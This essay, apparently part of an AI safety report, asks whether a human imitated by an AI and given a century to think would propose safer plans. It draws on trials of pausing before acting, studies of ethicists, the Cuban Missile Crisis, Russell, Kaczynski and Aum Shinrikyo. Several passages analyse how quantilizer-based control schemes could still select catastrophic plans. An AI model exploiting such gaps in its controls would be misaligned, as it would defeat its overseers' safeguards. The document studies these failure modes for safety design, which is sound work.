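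Group discussion doesn't always polarize people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public meets for a day or more to discuss political issues. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts with competing views, and receive briefing materials that people on different sides have checked for balance. At the end they fill in confidential questionnaires and don't have to agree on a verdict. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group that didn't attend.

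Fishkin has an obvious interest in his method's success, but the evidence goes beyond one event. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls and found little regular polarization. This is probably partly because a random sample includes people who disagree. Moderators and rules seem to help too. In Finland, Kim Strandberg and colleagues put like-minded people in groups and let some groups talk freely, while others had a moderator and discussion rules. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme.

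This suggests that designers who imitate a committee should choose members who disagree, ask for their private judgments before they talk, and also imitate a good moderator. It's less clear how well these measures would work over a century. A deliberative poll lasts a few days, and then the participants go home and talk to people who weren't there. Members of a committee in a stopped world would hear only one another for decades, and the moderator would eventually stop being an outsider.

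Balanced briefings would be even harder to provide. Organizers can prepare one on immigration because people have argued about it for generations, and each side can say what the other has left out. When the committee invents a new plan, nobody has argued against it yet, and only the committee is available to write the objections.

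## Experiments on pausing before acting

Much serious violence happens within seconds of an insult, before anyone has time to think up an unusual plan or talk herself into one. In several large field experiments, researchers taught people to stop and think at such moments, then counted arrests and injuries. The results are the best evidence that thinking before acting prevents real harm.

A pause can prevent violence without improving anyone's thinking, because anger fades and the chance to hit someone may pass. A person can also use the pause to reconsider, and realize that a stranger's scowl wasn't meant for her. Only reconsidering could keep helping someone who thinks for a century while the world around them is stopped.

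### Teaching teenagers to slow down

The nonprofit Youth Guidance runs Becoming a Man, a school program for boys in poor Chicago neighborhoods. In the first exercise, the boys pair up, and one boy in each pair has 30 seconds to get a ball from the other. Almost all use force. The counselor points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boys who had it usually say they would have handed it over. Counselors teach the boys to check whether their first reading of a situation is right. They don't tell the boys never to fight, because a boy who never fights back can become a target.

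*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomized trials of the program. The first offered weekly one-hour sessions for a school year and involved 2,740 boys, including the control group. The second involved 2,064 boys and lasted two years. About half of the boys offered the program attended at least one session. The table shows arrests for violent crime per 100 participants, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. The second-year records cover only eight to ten months.

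| Period | Expected without the program | Effect of taking part | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, program year | 18.6 | −8.3 | −16.0 to −0.6 |
| First trial, year after the program | 9.2 | +0.1 | −6.5 to +6.8 |
| Second trial, first program year | 12.1 | −3.6 | −9.8 to +2.6 |
| Second trial, second program year | 11.0 | −5.5 | −11.4 to +0.4 |

In the two trials combined, violent-crime arrests fell by 40% during the program, with an interval from 9% to 72%. So the program probably worked while it lasted, but its effect could have been much smaller than the headline figures of 45% and 50%. In the first trial the effect on arrests was gone a year later, although participants were still more likely to finish high school. Heller and colleagues raise the possibility that boys learn to slow down as they get older anyway, and that the program only speeds this up.

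Arrests for property and drug crimes hardly changed. We would expect this if the program mainly restrains impulses, since selling drugs takes some planning. But the estimates are so imprecise that they can't rule out even a halving of drug arrests.

To test whether the program slowed the boys down, Heller and colleagues had 490 boys from the second trial play a game. Each boy had $10 and heard over a walkie-talkie that a partner from his school had taken $6 of it. (The partner didn't exist.) He could then take money from the partner in return. Boys without the program typically decided in 1.1 seconds, and the program increased that time by about 80%. It didn't make them take any less. The researchers had not expected it to, because the program teaches boys to judge when retaliation is worthwhile.

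The researchers estimate that slowing down could explain about a third of the fall in arrests. This estimate depends on a link between slower decisions and fewer arrests in the control group, which was not statistically significant and could have other causes. The boys also slowed down by only about one second. That may be long enough to notice another way of reading an insult, but we can learn little from it about what people do with a year to think.

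### Later trials of the same program

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) adds two more trials, for a total of 9,804 young people, and the new results are much less encouraging. In one trial, which also tested math tutoring, the program seemed, if anything, to make both arrests and schooling worse. The other had mixed results. Across all four trials, the program reduced violent-crime arrests by 19% to 37%, depending on which period the researchers counted. Only the high end of that range was statistically significant.

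The researchers could not explain why the trials differed. The schools in the trial with the worst results tended to be in safer neighborhoods and may have been better organized. Perhaps learning to slow down does little for boys who rarely face situations where haste is dangerous. If so, it would do even less for a scientist at a desk. But the data didn't clearly support this or any other explanation. A survey of the boys in two of the trials also found no clear change in how automatically they reported reacting.

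### Training police officers

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) tested a similar idea on 2,070 Chicago police officers. About half were randomly assigned to 16 hours of training, in which they learned to notice when they were assuming the worst or taking someone's behavior personally. They practiced describing only what a camera would see and asking themselves what else they could be missing.

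Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often than the control group (95% interval from a 47% reduction to no change). Arrests that often come from an officer's irritation, such as those for disorderly conduct, also fell by 23% (interval from almost zero to 46%). The officers were about as active as before and took roughly half as many days off for injuries, so they weren't just avoiding trouble. The effects seem to have faded later in the year, though the estimates are too imprecise to show when.

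This experiment provides better evidence than the Chicago school trials that people reconsidered their first impressions. In one test, officers watched a nine-second video in which a driver jumps out of his car as soon as the police stop him. Small details show that he is near a hospital. Of the untrained officers, 58% thought of at least one explanation in which he needed help, and training raised that by about 6 percentage points. Trained officers were also better at recalling details that contradicted their conclusion.

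However, they didn't take longer. When officers looked at pictures of ambiguous scenes, those with training spent no more time looking and then chose an interpretation slightly faster. Dube and colleagues had expected the trained officers to be slower, and suggest that they had already considered the alternatives while looking at the picture. If that's right, the officers benefited from a habit of looking for other explanations, and extra thinking time without the habit might have achieved nothing. A designer might then do more to make an imitated human safe by choosing someone with this habit than by giving her another decade to think.

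In simulated encounters, the training made officers about 5 percentage points more likely to shoot at people who posed a deadly threat, but no more likely to shoot at anyone else. Trained officers had more practice with the simulators, which may explain some of this difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to equate good judgment with restraint, because a person who thinks clearly will use force more readily when she believes it is justified. The researchers knew which of the simulated people were dangerous, but nobody can check in advance whether a human given a long time to think is right about when drastic action is necessary.

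We also can't tell whether the training affected the rare, worst outcomes, which would matter most for a quantilizer. The 2,070 officers used lethal force only 20 times in the year after the training, too few for Dube and colleagues to detect a change.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The longest-lasting effects come from Liberia, where Christopher Blattman and colleagues recruited 999 men, many of them involved in crime. They randomly offered the men eight weeks of group therapy, $200 in cash, both, or neither. The therapy taught them to manage their emotions and to stop thinking of themselves as criminals. A month later, the men who received therapy were committing about 30% fewer thefts and robberies than the control group. After a year, the effect of therapy alone had weakened, but men who received cash after therapy were still doing much better.

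Ten years later, the researchers interviewed 833 of the men again. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years* reports that men who had received therapy, with or without cash, were about half as likely as the control group to rob people, sell drugs or get into street fights. The benefits were concentrated among the men at highest risk, and the evidence was most robust for therapy with cash.

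The effect extends beyond impulsive violence, since robbery and drug dealing often take planning. But the therapy did much more than teach men to pause. A man who sees himself differently may find new work and new friends who help him stay out of trouble, and the cash may have helped him start. Someone alone in a stopped world wouldn't have that support. The trial suggests that a person's view of herself can restrain her for a decade, but it doesn't show that ten years of thinking would do the same.

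### Waiting periods and delayed retaliation

Some US states make people wait several days between buying a handgun and taking it home. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied changes in these laws since 1970, and in 2017 they estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. States choose their own laws, so this was not a randomized experiment. But a federal law that took effect in 1994 temporarily imposed a waiting period on some states, and a second test based on that change also suggested that waiting saves lives.

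Nobody teaches gun buyers to think during the wait. Some may reconsider, but others may just calm down, or find that the person they wanted to shoot has left town. The study can't separate these explanations. A waiting period also doesn't stop someone who plans a murder a month ahead, because he can buy the gun early.

Experiments on retaliation come closer to isolating the effect of time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Neither player gets anything after a rejection, so rejecting a low offer is a costly way to punish the proposer. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found in 2011 that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they decided at once, but 60% to 80% when they decided about ten minutes later.

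That is a very large effect for such a short delay, but longer delays have had less consistent results. In 2015, Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz reported a large internet experiment in which some players had 24 hours to cool off. The delay reduced rejections when people bargained over lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they bargained over cash. In the punishment experiments by Philippsen and colleagues, a 30-second wait made people punish exploiters more.

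The players in Grimm and Mengel's experiment learned nothing new about the offer during the delay. They may have thought about it and decided that a little money was better than none, or their anger may have faded until the money seemed more important. If the change came mostly from fading anger, waiting helps only until a person is calm, and waiting a century would help no more than waiting overnight.

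### Harm that takes planning

Most killings in the United States seem to be the kind that a pause might prevent. *Becoming a Man*, the University of Chicago Crime Lab's summary of its work on the program, reports that gun violence is not usually planned and that most homicides begin as arguments. A staff member at Chicago's juvenile detention center told Heller and colleagues that about 80% of the young people there wouldn't be inside if they could have ten minutes of their lives back. He thought the other 20% would hurt people unless someone locked them up.

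If he was right and 80% of harm is impulsive, then learning to pause would cut total harm by 40%, assuming it halves impulsive harm and has no effect on planned harm. Impulses probably matter far less for someone who writes plans at a desk. If they account for only 1% of the probability that she causes a catastrophe, halving them reduces that probability by 0.5%. Long thought would cancel that reduction if it raised the planned part by slightly more than 0.5%.

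The head of the Parkinson's fund is unlikely to release a contagious virus in a fit of temper, because she would first have to spend years patiently designing it. Lack of time currently protects the world from many plans like this. More time to think would remove that protection, even if it also made her calmer.

Impulsive harm matters even less with a quantilizer. A plan she writes in a rage will rarely score well as a way to cure Parkinson's, so the quantilizer would usually discard it anyway. The catastrophic plans it keeps are more likely to be ones she worked on carefully, and none of these experiments measured how often people produce such plans.

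The habit of reconsidering could still help her, since a long plan can start from a hasty judgment. She might decide in the first week that regulators oppose her because they don't care about patients, then spend thirty years working out how to get around them. If she had asked early on what else could explain their objections, she might have discovered that they were right about the risk. She could ask the same question every year, but the police training seems to have worn off within months, and after thirty years she may have forgotten that her view of the regulators was a guess.

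The case for extra time is much stronger when the imitated human has to respond to an emergency. An officer who hears that enemy missiles are coming may have only ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. If she could fit a month of thought into those ten minutes, she could get over her panic, consider whether a faulty sensor had caused the alarm, and still respond in time if the attack was real.

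## Historical cases and studies of people who thought for years

No experiment has kept anyone thinking about one question for years, but some people do this for a living, and a few have done it alone and then acted on their conclusions. Their lives are the only direct evidence about the effects of thinking for years about serious matters. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment's results would be, because these people also age, read the news, make friends and enemies, and live through other events that could also change their views.

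### Professional ethicists

Ethics professors spend whole careers on questions about harm and duty. If such thinking made people behave better, we'd expect ethicists to behave better than their colleagues. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared how often ethicists and other philosophers violated 17 norms, some of them debatable. The table gives a selection.

| Behavior | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
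|---|---|---|
| Did not pay a conference registration fee | 26% | 24% |
| Did not answer an email from a student | 38% | 41% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Reported giving less than 3% of income to charity | 34% | 58% |
| Average of all 17 measures | 30.1% | 31.0% |

Overall, ethicists and other philosophers behave almost identically. The one large difference, in charitable giving, is self-reported. When the researchers promised to donate $10 for each completed survey, the response rate rose from 59% to 67% among other philosophers but did not rise among ethicists.

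Ethicists' opinions do differ from other professors'. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects. Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the rest. Later surveys of 417 professors in German-speaking countries and 368 in China also found that ethicists behaved much like their colleagues on most issues. In the German-speaking countries, though, ethicists held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it.

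So a career in ethics seems to change what people believe more than what they do. This is not very reassuring about an imitated human, because other people would carry out her plans. These studies also concern small matters, and none of the 17 measures comes close to a catastrophe. And because people choose to become ethicists, we don't know how the same people would have behaved in another job.

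### Whether experts judge more consistently

Long practice may not make someone's judgments steadier. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One question described a disaster that threatened hundreds of lives and offered a choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of the philosophers gambled. When it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 32% did. The gap was about as large for the others (83% and 43%).

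The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants judged the trolley switch and a case in which someone kills one person more directly to save five, by pushing him or dropping him through a trapdoor. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad if they saw the switch first, and 56% if they saw it second. The order affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion no less than other philosophers.

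Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording affected them just as much. Waiting did make them judge pushing or dropping the victim more harshly, which is weak evidence that thinking makes people more cautious.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report slightly more favorable results for experts. They tested five framing effects and found that changing the wording from "saved" to "killed" swayed laypeople but did not significantly affect moral philosophers. Across all five effects together, however, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

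This looks like a blind spot that repeated checking can't remove. If a philosopher's verdict on killing one to save five depends on which case she read first, a century of thought could start from a verdict set by whichever case she happened to think of first. She would have time to notice the problem and reconsider the cases in every order, but the philosophers in the experiment also had years to do that, and many of them knew about these effects.

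### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The best-documented case of people becoming more cautious as they thought began on October 16, 1962, when President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He recorded the first meeting with his advisers. In the transcript, part of JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996), Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposes either a quick air strike or a slower build-up of pressure with allies. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warns that a strike would have to hit airfields as well, and might kill two or three thousand Cubans. A naval blockade is mentioned only as an addition to an attack. Towards the end, Kennedy says they are certainly going to take out the missiles, and leaves open only how much else to attack.

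The options widened quickly. Naftali and Zelikow recount in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* that after the meeting, the Pentagon studied a quick strike while the State Department looked for ways to act without surprising allies. The president's brother Robert Kennedy writes in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the group began to discuss a blockade that same afternoon and evening, and that by Wednesday McNamara was the blockade's strongest advocate.

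Others took longer to change their minds. In *Memorandum for Discussion*, CIA director John McCone (1962) wanted to give the Soviets 24 hours and then launch a massive surprise strike. By Saturday, he preferred to start with a blockade and attack only if the Soviets hadn't begun to dismantle the missiles within 72 hours.

Opinion shifted back and forth. By Thursday night most of the group favored a blockade, but the president's questions unsettled them again, and Robert Kennedy recalls that some people went from supporting an air strike to supporting no action within one meeting. On Friday they split into groups, wrote out the rival plans in detail, and criticized each other's drafts.

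The minutes of the National Security Council (1962) record the final argument on Saturday, October 20. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. McNamara said a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. The president chose the blockade but ordered the military to be ready for an air strike within three days.

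In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), President Kennedy says that if they'd had to act within the first 24 hours, they probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently. Robert Kennedy also thought that deciding that quickly would have been far riskier. People who win tend to praise their own methods, and Robert Kennedy's memoir doesn't fully match the record. He presents himself as a supporter of the blockade who argued on moral grounds, but in the minutes he agrees with Taylor about the last chance before backing a blockade with an air strike to follow if necessary. Still, the recording of the first morning supports the brothers' main claim that the delay mattered, because it shows that the president had all but decided to attack.

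The congressional leaders were a rough comparison group. When the president told them about the missiles on Monday, several wanted an attack or an invasion. He noticed that they were reacting much as his own group had on the first day.

It's much less clear that thinking alone made the difference. During those days the advisers received new photographs and military estimates, and they had to answer each other's objections. Someone alone in a stopped world would have only the objections she could think of herself. Time didn't change everyone's mind either. At a Friday meeting recorded in *John F. Kennedy* (Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001), the Joint Chiefs still recommended a massive strike without warning. Officials had planned the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba for more than a year, yet the president received unanimous advice that he himself said was wrong. Robert Kennedy concluded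 that a president needs conflicting opinions as well as time.

More thought also could not have told the Americans what was already in Cuba. On October 27 the Joint Chiefs recommended an attack within 36 hours, believing that the nuclear warheads had not arrived. According to Time magazine, Americans learned 30 years later that 162 warheads were on the island. The blockade was safer partly because it depended less on the Joint Chiefs being right about the warheads. The president liked it because he could take stronger steps later if it failed, but could not undo an air strike. A person who thinks alone for a century could become cautious in the same way without learning any new facts, by taking seriously the possibility that she has missed something.

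### Russell and von Neumann

Bertrand Russell was a careful thinker who reached a drastic conclusion about nuclear weapons. He helped found modern logic, and he had gone to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In a letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell said that since the rejection he had urged friendly nations to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted inspection.

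In 1947 he called it highly probable that the Soviet government would give in to the threat, and argued that if it didn't, a war in the next year or two might be short, since only one side would have atomic bombs. In the 1948 letter he granted that Soviet armies might overrun western Europe and that its civilization might be lost for centuries, but still judged that the war would be worthwhile.

Scholars disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, holds that he did, while Ray Perkins holds that Russell didn't think his proposal would lead to one. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* argues that he proposed a conditional threat in order to prevent a war, and that some of his later statements about it were inaccurate. His most quoted remark, which Time dates to November 1948, is that the West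 must either fight Russia before it had the atomic bomb or surrender. The Spectator (1996) reports that when the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war, he said it was "entirely true".

The letter seems to settle the main point, that he proposed a threat and was prepared to carry it out. For a quantilizer, such a threat adds to the probability of catastrophe in proportion to how often it fails. If a person would choose the threat half the time, and one threat in ten led to atomic war, her probability of catastrophe, p, would be at least 5%, even if she sincerely hoped for peace.

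Events seem to have changed Russell's mind more than further reflection did. The Spectator traces the change to the news that the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, and he spent his last years campaigning for disarmament. An imitated human who thinks for years would never get such news, so if she reached Russell's 1948 position, she might stay there.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb and helped to found game theory, is often cited alongside Russell as an advocate of attacking first, but the evidence about him is thinner. According to a 1957 obituary in Life magazine, he said in 1950 that if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Someone else recalled that remark, and von Neumann doesn't seem to have published an argument for it. In a 1951 letter he wrote that the conflict would very probably end in all-out war, but what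 he recommended was arming as fast as possible.

His hatred of communism was much older than his work on game theory, which people often suppose led him to this view. It went back at least to 1919, when he was 15 and his family fled a short-lived communist government in Hungary. He was also famous for how fast he thought, so we can learn little from him about the effect of time. At most, his case is evidence that great intelligence doesn't protect a person from drastic opinions.

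### Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo

Theodore Kaczynski's life can be read as a warning about long thought. A gifted mathematician, he left a post at Berkeley in 1969 and moved two years later to a Montana cabin without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 newspapers published his 35,000-word essay, in which he argued that industrial technology is destroying human freedom and called for a revolution to bring it down.

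Ted Kaczynski's own writings suggest that his hatred came before his years of thinking alone, and that much of the later thinking served to justify it. He wrote that he first decided he could kill people he hated in 1966, when he was a graduate student, well before he moved to his cabin. In a 1971 journal entry he gave his motive as personal revenge and said he didn't expect to achieve anything by it. He did already dislike modern technology, and he found support for his views in books, especially those of the French thinker Jacques Ellul.

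Isolation probably made this worse. He cut himself off from most of his family, so hardly anyone could argue with him or notice how extreme he had become. When the essay appeared, his brother and his brother's wife recognized the ideas and went to the authorities. But some of his anger came from events. He told an interviewer that he turned to revenge in 1983 after finding a new road through one of his favorite places, although he had already been sending bombs for five years. A human who thought for years while the world was stopped would be isolated as he was, but no new events would anger them.

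The leaders of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo were isolated as a group. Shoko Asahara started the movement as a yoga class in 1984, and it attracted several well-trained scientists and doctors. Full-time members gave up their property, broke with their families, lived together and slept little. Asahara taught that the world was heading for a final war, and that killing a person could be a kindness if it saved them from bad karma. In 1994 and 1995 the group released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and on the Tokyo subway, killing more than 20 people.

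Here, too, violence came before the grand plan. A member died during harsh religious training in 1988, and the leaders hid the death. The next year members killed a man who knew about it and wanted to leave, and then murdered a lawyer who was helping families oppose the group, along with his wife and baby son. All 25 of the group's candidates lost in the 1990 election, and the leaders became still more hostile to the outside world. The group had gone from a yoga class to murder in only about five years. Each crime gave the leaders something to hide and another reason to believe the doctrine that excused it.

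These cases are better evidence about the effects of isolation than about the effects of time. Kaczynski had almost nobody to disagree with him, and Asahara's followers had left behind everyone who might have disagreed with them. Experiments on group polarization suggest that a committee whose members talk only to each other can also drift toward extreme views.

### What the cases leave out

Biographers write about Kaczynski because he killed people, and historians study October 1962 because it could have ended in nuclear war, but nobody keeps a count of the people who thought alone for decades and harmed no one. For more than 900 years, Carthusian monks have spent most of their lives alone in their cells, but they rarely appear in discussions of the effects of solitude.

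We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many people thought for years. Suppose half of all people who commit planned mass murder had brooded for years beforehand. If 50 such killers came from a million people who had brooded that long, the risk would be one in 20,000, but if they came from ten thousand, it would be one in 200. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The monks don't settle the question either, because they choose that life and follow a strict rule. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million long thinkers causes a catastrophe, we would need records of about three million of them with no catastrophes.

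The effect of time is just as hard to separate from the other influences in each case. Kaczynski had solitude and an old hatred, Aum's leaders had a doctrine and crimes to conceal, and the president's advisers had new intelligence and opponents in their meetings.

### What screening would remove

Designers would choose to imitate someone they trusted, after interviews, background checks and perhaps years of acquaintance. That should exclude most people like Asahara, who wanted power and obedience. It might exclude Kaczynski, but only if the screeners looked beyond his career as a brilliant young professor, since the warning signs were mostly in his private thoughts.

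Screening would be much less likely to exclude people like Russell, who had no wish to hurt anyone. In 1918 he would have seemed very unlikely ever to recommend an atomic war, yet thirty years later he recommended threatening one. Von Neumann passed real screening when the Senate confirmed him as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955. The generals who wanted to bomb Cuba were also among the most thoroughly vetted people in the country. Background checks screen for malice, instability and disloyalty, but a decent person can reach a terrible conclusion through an argument she finds convincing. Choosing professional ethicists wouldn't obviously help, given how unsteady their judgments are.

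Screeners also have to judge her before she starts to think. Testing how she changes over a week or a month would be well worth doing, but they can't observe her after a century.

A small remaining doubt could matter a great deal. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would nearly always choose something catastrophic after a century alone, that the rest never would, and that screening removes 99% of the dangerous people. About one in 100,000 of those who pass would then be dangerous. If designers could exactly copy someone who passed, the total risk would also be about one in 100,000, because a quantilizer can't select catastrophic plans that a safe person would never choose.

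But the imitator has to predict her, and nobody has seen her after a hundred years of thought. If it can't predict which kind of person she would become, it has to assign a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to the dangerous kind. A small share of the plans in the base distribution then come from that dangerous version of her, and the quantilizer can select them. If those plans score well and q is 1/1,000, it would choose a catastrophic one up to 1% of the time, even if the real woman would never have harmed anyone.

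## Arguments about what centuries of reflection would do

The oldest person on record lived to 122, so nobody has ever spent centuries thinking about anything. Claims about what someone would conclude after centuries of thought have to start from premises about how people reason, and we can only judge how plausible each premise is. These claims matter because some proposals for safe AI rely on such a person.

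### Proposals that rely on very long reflection

Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way of working out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea precise by defining the values to adopt as whatever a simulated human would eventually settle on in an imaginary environment with powerful resources. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the scheme, describes the person spending centuries reflecting on the nature of the good and then returning a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. Nobody has to run the simulation. The post compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to state and very hard to compute, though a capable AI might still estimate the answer.

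Christiano claimed that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a version for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The same reasoning can go much further, to what Fred would want after years of education. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* bases the target on what people would want if they could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments.

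Yudkowsky calls the gap between Fred and this wiser Fred "distance". It is short if Fred would readily agree with the wiser Fred's conclusion once someone explained it, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates how long the distance can be by comparing a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually go blank.

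### Doubt as a reason for caution

One argument that reflection makes people cautious has three premises. Someone who thinks for a very long time will find that she was wrong about many things she was sure of. She will infer that she is probably wrong about other things too. And someone who may be wrong should avoid plans that nobody can undo.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is weaker. Suppose the head of the Parkinson's fund finds 50 flaws in her virus plan in the first year, ten in the second and none in the next thirty years. She could conclude that she is prone to mistakes, or that she has now fixed all the flaws. But she would also find nothing for thirty years if the remaining flaws were ones she couldn't notice.

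The third premise depends on option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. To use invented figures, suppose the virus does 100 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it isn't, and that she could find out which by running a one-year trial.

| Her confidence that the virus is safe | Value of releasing it now | Value of running a trial first | Gain from waiting |
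|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 99% | 98 | 99 | 1 |

If a year's delay does 5 units of harm, she runs the trial at 60% or 90% confidence and skips it at 99%. The gain from waiting is the chance that she is wrong multiplied by the possible harm, so it shrinks as she becomes more confident. The main weakness of the argument for caution is that a person who has settled her doubts no longer has this reason to wait, even if she settled them incorrectly. Greater stakes strengthen the argument. With 10,000 units of possible harm, she would skip the trial only if she were more than 99.95% sure, though people do sometimes feel that sure.

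A better reply is that thought can't settle every doubt. In a century she may be able to decide what she values or find an error in a calculation, but she can't work out by thought alone how a real virus will mutate in real people. If she keeps track of which doubts thought can settle, she should still want the trial after three hundred years. But she may lose track, because an assumption she has relied on for decades could come to feel like something she has observed.

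Under Yudkowsky's proposal, where the future depends on choices that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave them open. It should also listen more readily to "no" than to "yes". He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

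Designers could heed a long-thinking human's warnings and be slow to follow her stranger proposals. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of her possible responses, would do the opposite, because warnings get low scores. If she would write "don't do this" 95% of the time and send a plan the other 5%, a quantilizer with q = 1/20 would discard all the warnings and pick one of the plans. To prevent this, the designers would have to count the warnings before selecting a response.

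Moral uncertainty works much like uncertainty about facts. Suppose the head of the fund gives 70% credence to a moral view that counts only gains in health, on which releasing the virus is worth +10. She gives 30% to a view on which infecting people without their consent is a grave wrong, worth −50. The weighted total is −8, so she doesn't release it. If a century of argument lowers her credence in the second view to 10%, while the facts about the virus stay the same, the total becomes +4 and she releases it.

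There is also no agreed way to compare how much is at stake under different moral views. If someone gives weight to many views, one with astronomically high stakes can outweigh all the others even if they think it is probably false, so considering many views doesn't always make people cautious.

### The most optimistic of many actors

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a reason for caution that applies even to people with good judgment and good intentions. If several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on her own view of whether it would do good, the step happens more often than it should, because only one person has to overrate it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar problem of overbidding at auctions.

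The chance that at least one laboratory mistakenly thinks releasing a virus would do good grows quickly with the number of laboratories. If the release would do one unit of harm, and each laboratory's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit, a single laboratory has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one makes it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Common real-life examples include leaking information about weapons, one country deciding to alter the climate, and introducing rabbits to Australia.

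Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the others think instead of acting alone. A person with time to reflect could work this out herself, reasoning that if other laboratories could have released such a virus and none did, they may have seen a problem.

She might also talk herself out of this caution. She could say that nobody else has thought about the plan for three hundred years, so the others' inaction shows only that they never had the idea. That may be true, but someone who had made a terrible mistake could say it just as sincerely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* would encourage her further, since it points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The paper may well be right about people who act alone in general, but a long list of useful mavericks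 is weak evidence about rare disasters.

The curse can also affect one person who keeps reconsidering a decision. Suppose she reviews the virus plan every year and has a 1% chance each time of wrongly approving it. If her yearly mistakes are independent and she stops as soon as she approves the plan, she has a 63% chance of approving it within a century. Designers could avoid this by deciding in advance how long she will think, or by accepting only plans that she still approves after several more reviews.

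### Tiny chances of vast value

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a certain good if the outcome is good enough. There is a simple argument for this view, although it sounds absurd, and someone with centuries to think would come across it.

A plan with a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than one that is sure to save 1,000. Cutting the probability by another 1% of its value and multiplying the lives by ten again seems better still, and so does every later swap of the same kind. Someone who makes 2,000 of these swaps has given up a sure thing for about one chance in 540 million of saving an unimaginable number of people. If each plan is better than the one before, and "better" carries over from one comparison to the next, the last plan is the best.

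To resist, she has to say that one of the swaps was a mistake, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found that all of these responses have unpleasant consequences. People in a hurry avoid the problem because they never get past the first few swaps.

It isn't obvious that a fanatic would release the virus. She might think it has a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing countless future generations from disease, but it might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, which would be a reason never to go near it. Her choice would depend on how she compared two tiny probabilities for which she has no evidence. She could end up extremely cautious or extremely radical, and a new argument could change her mind.

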